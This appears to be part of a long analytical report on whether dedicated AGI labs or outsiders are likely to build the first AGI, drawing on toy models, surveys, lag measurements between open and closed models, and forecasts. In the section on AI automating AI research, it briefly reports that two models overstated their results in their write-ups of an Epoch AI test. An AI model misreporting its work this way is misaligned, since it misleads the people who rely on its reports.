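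The dedicated projects might all share an approach that fails, and this is the best reason to think outsiders still have a chance when there are many such projects. Suppose the shared approach has an 80% chance of working. If it works, outsiders have a 30% chance of making the breakthrough when there are few dedicated projects, but only a 5% chance when there are many. If it fails, they have a 70% chance regardless of the number of projects. Their overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 with few projects and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18 with many. Adding more projects that use the same approach can never lower it below 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the simple race, where every team's chances were independent, a hundred projects were enough to cut the outsiders' chance to 2%.

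The size of the effect depends mostly on how likely the shared approach is to work:

| Probability that the shared approach works | Outsiders' chance, few projects | Outsiders' chance, many projects | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 18% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 35% |
| 20% | 62% | 57% | 56% |

In this example, extra projects never improve outsiders' chances of a breakthrough, but they reduce those chances less if the approach is doubtful. Somebody who expects language models to fail therefore has little reason to care how many companies are building them.

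The odds would also change over time. Suppose the many projects have a 90% chance of succeeding within ten years if the approach is right, and nobody succeeds in that time if it is wrong. Ten years without success would then raise the probability that the approach is wrong from 20% to 71%, and the outsiders' chance from 18% to 51%.

The 70% figure is much more plausible for a key idea than for the first finished system, because the large projects could copy a better approach if an outsider found one. If the large projects then finished first four times out of five, the outsiders' 70% would fall to 14%, and their minimum overall chance would fall from 14% to about 3%.

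### How similar are the projects?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software that sorts papers by subject to measure how varied AI research was, and found that this variety had stagnated in recent years. Research that involved companies covered a narrower range of subjects than academic research and had more influence, judging by citations and collaborations. Company researchers concentrated on kinds of deep learning that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, ethics, and uses such as health care.

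Economists have several explanations for this crowding. In a model by Daron Acemoglu that Klinger and colleagues discuss, researchers can improve the dominant technology or maintain an alternative. They have strong incentives to improve the dominant one, even when everybody would benefit if some of them maintained the alternative, because whoever does so gets only a small part of the benefit. In another model, firms race to do the research that pays off soonest and neglect work that would be worth more later. But in the model discussed earlier, in which fiercer competition lowers profits, firms try a wider variety of approaches, so theory doesn't settle whether more AGI projects would mean more variety.

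Success can also reinforce itself. Researchers had most of the main ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but the methods only took off in the 2010s, when graphics chips and large datasets made them practical. Investors then paid for more chips and data, which made deep learning even more attractive. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery", because an idea can succeed by suiting the available machines, while a better idea that suits them poorly might go unused for decades.

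Klinger and colleagues last revised their paper in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it does not cover the boom that followed. It is also about AI research in general, not just dedicated projects. This matters because if the shared approach fails, outsiders who use the same methods as OpenAI will fail for the same reasons. If most outsiders use those methods, a 70% chance for them in that case is too high. The greater variety of academic research is a better sign for outsiders, since somebody has to be working on the alternative before it can succeed.

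The largest dedicated projects seem to have become more alike. Two of the four largest in 2020 were trying to simulate brains, while all three leaders in 2026 rely on language models. The dozens of small projects probably remain more varied, but they have very little of the money.

However, the shared approach keeps changing. In 2018 it meant training a transformer to predict text. Since then developers have added human feedback, much longer reasoning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The dedicated projects would all fail only if their current method and every change they make to it were inadequate.

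### How many researchers doubt that scaling will work?

The best-known evidence of doubt is a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

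About two-thirds of the people in the survey worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Academics have less reason than company staff to exaggerate what AI will do, but they see fewer unpublished results, and hardly any of them can train a leading model. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the questions on AGI attracted a share in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 76% represents only about 110 to 200 people.

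The figure also doesn't mean that the shared approach has a 76% chance of failing. A respondent who thought scaling had a 40% chance of working could reasonably call it unlikely. Someone can also doubt that scaling will be enough but still expect a dedicated project, such as OpenAI's or Google's, to discover whatever else AGI needs.

The survey is also old by AI standards. Since AAAI published it in March 2025, language models have helped solve famous open problems in mathematics and have learned to complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This counts against the view, held by nearly 62% of respondents, that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules, as a logic program does. Language models now reason very well in mathematics with far less reliance on symbolic techniques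 than most respondents expected, though some systems use symbolic software to check their proofs.

The recent results provide less evidence about the other weaknesses the report describes, which The Decoder lists as long-term planning, learning continuously, remembering particular events, understanding causes and dealing with the physical world. Models have been less impressive at open-ended research than at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer at once.

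AGI forecasts made in 2026 still vary widely. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted in October that AGI would arrive in 2027, without defining it. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median date of 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

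The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before several of the year's most impressive results, so its median might be earlier now. A late date also doesn't imply that the shared approach is wrong, because language models could meet both standards slowly, or meet the one for ability long before the one for cost. But 24 years is a long time for a single approach to stay dominant, and would give outsiders many more chances to find a better one.

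A newer expert assessment is sceptical of scaling but not of AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes the conclusions of a 12-person panel that Stanford University convened to review the past five years of AI. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of that period, but thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much. It expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. The leading developers are already working on all three. Smaller models would help outsiders more, because more of them could afford to train one. (The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, also served on the AAAI panel, so the two reports are not entirely independent.)

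### What critics think is missing

Two of the most prominent critics are Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who both helped invent methods that today's AI depends on. LeCun pioneered a kind of neural network that recognises images, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun calls large language models a dead end. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He accepts that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. He therefore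 wants to build "world models", which would learn how the world works and predict the results of an AI's actions.

The comparison with a teenager is a little unfair because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, although a language model has read far more than any teenager and is still not a good driver. A better reply to LeCun is that AGI may not need to drive. Hendrycks and his co-authors left physical skills out of their definition, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered only non-physical work. By those standards, LeCun could be right about robots and OpenAI could still build the first AGI. His criticism matters more if office work also requires the kind of understanding that people get from living in the world. According to AAAI's chapter on AI with a physical body, text leaves out much common sense because writers assume that readers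 already have it, but a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes.

Sutton objects that language models learn from people instead of from experience. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that current AI was already very useful, but that language models have no goals and no reward to indicate whether they have done well (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). They imitate human writing, and developers have used up much of the best of it. An agent that learns by acting, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did when it played against itself, keeps producing new data and can discover things that no person has written down.

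This describes a language model's first stage of training well, but not the later ones. Reinforcement learning for reasoning provides such a reward, and the model can make as many attempts as its developer can afford. Sutton cites AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, as a success for learning from experience. DeepMind is a dedicated project, so at least one leading developer was already using part of the method he recommends.

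His criticism that models stop learning when training ends is harder to answer. A new employee gets better at a job by doing it, while a model's parameters normally stay the same no matter how many times it does a task. Developers can give a model notes from earlier sessions, but having notes is not the same as acquiring a skill.

If developers just keep training a network on new material, it tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes Sutton as saying that this is "totally curable". He bases this on continual backprop, a method he helped develop that regularly resets a few little-used parts of a network so that it can keep learning. He also says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he is unlikely to have measured this. If he is right that forgetting is curable,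 the large developers could probably add the cure to their existing models without replacing their shared approach.

The critics disagree about what should replace language models. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton criticised developers who treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. Sutton thinks a good model should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" LeCun and Sutton could both be right that something is missing, but probably at most one of them has chosen the best way to supply it.

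### Would an unorthodox winner be an outsider?

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. They had been working at Keen Technologies, an AGI start-up that the game developer John Carmack founded. According to 钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, their new company wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. A single H100 chip can use 700 watts. The agent would set itself smaller problems, learn a skill to solve each one, and use those skills to make longer plans. Sutton admits that nobody can build the full design yet, and says AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

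David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, led the work on AlphaGo and has also started a company that relies on reinforcement learning. LeCun's AMI Labs is pursuing world models. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", a term LeCun prefers to AGI, as Amodei prefers "powerful AI".

Oak Lab says it wants to build AGI, so it is a dedicated project. AMI Labs and Silver's company probably are too, if we classify them by the kind of system they hope to build. If any of them succeeded, it would be as an unorthodox dedicated project, like the Wrights', and not as an outsider.

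These laboratories are a greater threat to outsiders than their size suggests, because they compete in exactly the case where outsiders had the best odds. Suppose that they reduce outsiders' chance from 70% to 40% if the shared approach fails:

| Outsiders' chance of the breakthrough | Few similar projects | Many similar projects | Many similar projects and several unorthodox ones |
|---|---|---|---|
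| If the shared approach works (80%) | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| If it fails (20%) | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Overall | 38% | 18% | 12% |

Once there are many similar projects, adding more could lower outsiders' overall chance only from 18% to 14%, no matter how many are added. A few unorthodox laboratories lower it to 12%. An outsider should therefore worry more about a well-funded AGI project that tries something new than about another company that trains language models.

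Robotics may offer true outsiders their best chance. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who started to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. A company that wants a robot to fold laundry or stack shelves has to deal with the problems LeCun describes, whether or not it is pursuing AGI. If language models fail because they don't understand the physical world, such a company could find the missing idea while solving a customer's problem.

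### Could the large developers change course?

A large developer can cheaply protect itself against being wrong by paying for some research on other approaches. One per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would rent about 2,850 H100s for a year, far more than most universities could afford. But developers publish little about how they divide their budgets, so it is hard to tell how much they spend on other approaches.

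The examples are mixed. DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaFold as well as language models, so it has plenty of experience with other methods. Meta employed LeCun for years while he criticised language models, but he left to develop his alternative elsewhere. Managers may approve a small research group and still be reluctant to move thousands of chips from a product that earns billions of dollars to one that earns nothing.

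They would be much less reluctant once someone else had shown that the new method worked. OpenAI took a year to turn the transformer into the first GPT, Moonshot took less than a year to adopt Muon, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek had already been working on similar methods, so four months is probably too short for a completely unfamiliar idea. A year or so seems realistic to adopt a method that runs well on existing chips.

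A method that needed different hardware or years of data from robots would take longer to copy. The leaders' data centres would be worth less, and the hardware lottery that helped deep learning would work against the companies that had invested the most in it. Sutton's 20-watt agent is an extreme example. If it could learn everything it needed on so little power, a small team could afford to finish an AGI, and a thousand times as many chips might not be a decisive advantage.

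If the shared approach fails, the large developers may also use the models it produced to find a replacement. A language model that could never become an AGI might still be an excellent programmer and run thousands of experiments on other kinds of AI. Outsiders can rent similar models, but they have fewer chips for the experiments. The projects that followed the failed approach could therefore be in a much better position than Langley was after his second crash.

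## How far behind the leading labs are outsiders now, and do they stay outside?

In 2026, the best AI models that anyone can download were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. But most of the developers close behind the leaders are also trying to build AGI, and several large companies that once had other aims have adopted that goal. The short gap is therefore weak evidence that outsiders have a good chance.

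### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI tracks the gap with an index that combines many tests into one score. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, measured it for two Chinese models, first DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by CAISI's British counterpart AISI, covers only hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests, some public and some private.

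| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American | 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
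| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That is slightly above GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores 150, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months before Kimi K2.6 and scores 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4.

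Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to eight points on the index. The four-month figure may understate the gap, because Epoch AI also found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points takes nearly seven months. The lag measures how long ago the leaders had the follower's current score, and the follower may need longer than that to reach the leaders' current score.

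CAISI compares models using a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and fits the abilities and difficulties to the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

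The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about level with models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. It found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%.

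Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, followed a similar pattern in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the latest leading models at hacking. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, sometimes without meaning to, so the longer estimates of the lag are probably more accurate.

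The gap also seems to grow with the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and a model nearly seven months older on the 20-hour attack. AISI treats the attack result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. If the pattern holds for other kinds of work, followers are further behind on the long projects that an AGI would have to manage.

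In August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A university group with very little money can therefore examine and modify a model about as good as the previous year's best, which should improve its chance of finding a key idea.

### Are the close followers outsiders?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai made the open-weight models in these comparisons, and all three say they want to build AGI. So the lags mostly measure how far less wealthy dedicated projects are behind large ones. They can't be measured for outsiders that have no interest in training a general model.

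The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, is a better example of an outsider that has come close to the leading labs. In July 2026, it and Huawei announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to an AFP report in ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 the year before, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

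Xiaohongshu built its Olympiad system on its own model, dots-note-3.0, the smallest in a planned family of three. According to the company's description (Dots Studio, *dots3-note-prev*), the version it released in August has 280 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The Olympiad system used a separate branch of the model, running inside software that Xiaohongshu had built to generate and improve proofs (van Weelie 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*).

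The system wrote several possible proofs, searched them for gaps, revised them and repeated the process. It worked in ordinary mathematical language, without a program to verify each step, according to 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026).

Xiaohongshu has also benefited from the work of a dedicated project, DeepSeek. It built an earlier model that could interpret images, described in Xiaohongshu Tech REDtech's *dots.vlm1*, on DeepSeek's V3. The 2026 model uses a kind of attention identified in its description only as "DSA", which probably stands for DeepSeek sparse attention. DeepSeek's openness may therefore have helped an outsider get a perfect score before most dedicated projects did.

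Xiaohongshu's full marks in a competition for teenagers did not put it ahead of OpenAI in mathematics. In February, OpenAI had already tried an unreleased model on ten research-level problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). By August, an early version of its next major model, Astra, had solved ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade (Willison 2026).

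Xiaohongshu may not be an outsider for much longer. In April 2026 the company made its AI laboratory, Dots Studio, a top-level department, according to KrASIA's *Four years after ChatGPT, Xiaohongshu’s AI restraint gives way to urgency*. Dots says its mission is to "build frontier intelligence for everyday life", which could mean AGI or something much more modest. But the team's ambitions go well beyond social media, since it regards its system's self-criticism as a precondition for AI that improves itself.

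### How DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1

The best-known case of a follower catching up quickly took four months:

| Date | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | Releases early versions of o1 | |
| 20 November 2024 | | Releases a preview of R1 |
| 17 December 2024 | Opens the full o1 to developers | |
| 20 December 2024 | Announces o3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | | Releases R1 and explains its method |
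| 16 April 2025 | Releases o3 | |

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but o1 showed that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning. That helped DeepSeek by showing that the approach could work. DeepSeek also had a head start, since it had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, seven months before o1 and had chips paid for by its founder's hedge fund.

In DeepSeek's tests, R1 was about as good as the full o1 at mathematics and programming, only a month after developers got access to o1. R1 may have been less useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. The paper also says that more recent open-weight models can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. On Epoch AI's index, an improved R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2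 and o1 scores 142.7, so DeepSeek may not have caught up across a wider range of tasks until then.

### Why a short lag rarely puts a follower first

A follower that is always four months behind the leader can win only if something delays the leader or the follower gets lucky. How often that happens depends on how unpredictable the last stage is.

Suppose a follower expects to finish four months after the leader, but the actual gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. The follower then finishes first 25% of the time. With an expected lag of eight months, that falls to 9%. If the work is more predictable, with a standard deviation of two months, a follower four months behind finishes first only 2% of the time. These are its chances against one leader, but it would have to beat OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

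So far, catching up seems much easier than overtaking. Chinese developers have at times been only four months behind, but Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 had come from the United States. Followers can skip the experiments that failed for the leaders, which helps them catch up but doesn't help them do something nobody has done before.

A short lag would matter much more if the leaders stopped. If they all ran out of money or agreed to pause, a follower could reach their position within months. It would then have to come up with the next idea itself, as would everyone else.

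### What the public gap leaves out

Among models released by January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was about a month behind OpenAI's o1 on some tests. But OpenAI had already announced o1's replacement, o3, which it released three months after R1. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3, well above o1.

The size of this error depends on how long each side holds back its models. If the leader releases a model three months after building it, and the follower takes one month, a public lag of four months means a true lag of six. If the follower held its models back longer than the leader, the public lag would overstate the true one. That is less likely for companies that need to attract attention, though Xiaohongshu's Olympiad system was also unreleased when it got its perfect score.

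Some leading models have reached only a few users. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. When CAISI tested models on turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the possible results and GLM-5.2, released two months later, achieved 21%. Comparing GLM-5.2 only with models on general sale would have understated that gap.

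The error may soon grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. While the pause lasts, open-weight developers can catch up with Anthropic's released models without getting any closer to its best internal ones.

### Will AI research by AI widen the gap?

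If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the best AI might pull further ahead each year. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that on its tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models.

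At that rate, a model four months behind would have a horizon of about 12 hours, and one eight months behind would have a horizon of about six. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a larger difference in what the models can do.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI progress to speed up a lot. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If the forecast is right, outsiders have little time left to find a key idea, and a follower six months behind could be too late to matter.

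But Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) suggests the opposite. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

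These findings are compatible, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, whereas Epoch AI's test required a new idea. AI may be much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. If so, it would help the leading projects build the first finished system sooner, while people, including outsiders, would still supply many of the key ideas. Epoch AI tested only one invention, though, and the models are improving quickly.

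Faster research by the leaders widens the gap only if followers speed up less. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 50% faster and a follower's 25% faster. In a year, the leader does work that would have taken 18 months at the old pace and the follower does 15 months' worth, so a lead of four months' work grows to seven. The leader would speed up more because of its unreleased models and extra chips.

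A leader could also give up some of its advantage. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lag, so followers might seem to gain a lot.

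The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it should have better methods when it starts the delayed training. OpenAI and Google are free to carry on, and a follower that caught up with Anthropic would still have to catch up with them.

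### How outsiders become insiders

Since 2023, five of the world's largest technology companies have set up or expanded groups explicitly to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Company | Main change | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 | More capable and general AI |
| Amazon | Put Alexa's head scientist in charge of an AGI group in 2023, and opened another AGI laboratory in December 2024 | AGI, starting with agents that can use computers |
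| Meta | Adopted general intelligence as a goal in January 2024, and founded Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| Alibaba | Made AGI its main objective in February 2025 | AGI, and then superintelligence |
| Microsoft | Founded a superintelligence team in November 2025 | "Humanist superintelligence" |

Amazon's route was close to the "improved Siri" that hairyfigment suggested in 2015, but the company changed its goal before its assistant became generally intelligent. Microsoft had left most AGI work to OpenAI until a new agreement in October 2025 allowed it to pursue AGI independently. The 2020 survey had found no AGI project at Alibaba or Amazon.

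Some of these changes may be less dramatic than they sound. The name "superintelligence" helps with recruiting, and much of what Amazon's AGI group makes goes into Alexa and Amazon's cloud services. Meta and Microsoft had employed small groups interested in AGI for years. But all five companies now openly say they are working towards very general AI, so they count as having dedicated projects.

When outside teams adopt AGI as their goal, outsiders as a group become less likely to be first, even if nobody's work changes. In the simple race with ten projects, outsiders have a combined breakthrough rate of 2% a year and a 17% chance of being first. If the teams responsible for half of that rate adopt AGI as their goal but continue the same research, the outsiders' chance falls to 8%. The average wait for a breakthrough stays at about eight years.

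The outsiders most likely to succeed are also the most likely to become dedicated AGI projects. A company usually adopts AGI as a goal when its models become impressive or a rival's success convinces it that AGI is possible. For example, ten equally good outside teams might have a combined 30% chance of building the first AGI. If eight of them adopt AGI as a goal before they finish, the outsiders' chance in a later count would be only 6%. The other 24 points would be counted under dedicated projects, even though those eight teams did much of their work as outsiders.

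When an outside team becomes a dedicated project, this affects who finishes the first system far more than who has the key idea, because ideas the team published before the change still count as an outsider's work. But many of the Google researchers behind the methods that Cottier and colleagues counted joined a dedicated project in the 2023 merger. If they keep inventing at the same rate, the outsiders' share of new ideas will fall, because these researchers' new ideas no longer count as outside work.

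Most of the outsiders that could have afforded to finish an AGI have since started AGI projects of their own. Google, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft all had huge data centres and profitable businesses before they declared an interest in AGI. Very few of the remaining outsiders could pay for a leading training run.

### Who do forecasters expect to be first?

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) collects predictions about the first finished system. In November 2025, its 61 forecasters gave Google's parent company, Alphabet, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. That left 26% for everyone else.

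Only 61 people made these forecasts, and they did so before Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026, so its share would probably be higher now. If AGI proves difficult, the question could stay open until the end of 2075.

The 26% has to cover xAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and every other dedicated project, as well as companies that do not exist yet, so true outsiders account for only part of it. If their share is a fifth, they have about a 5% chance of building the first AGI.
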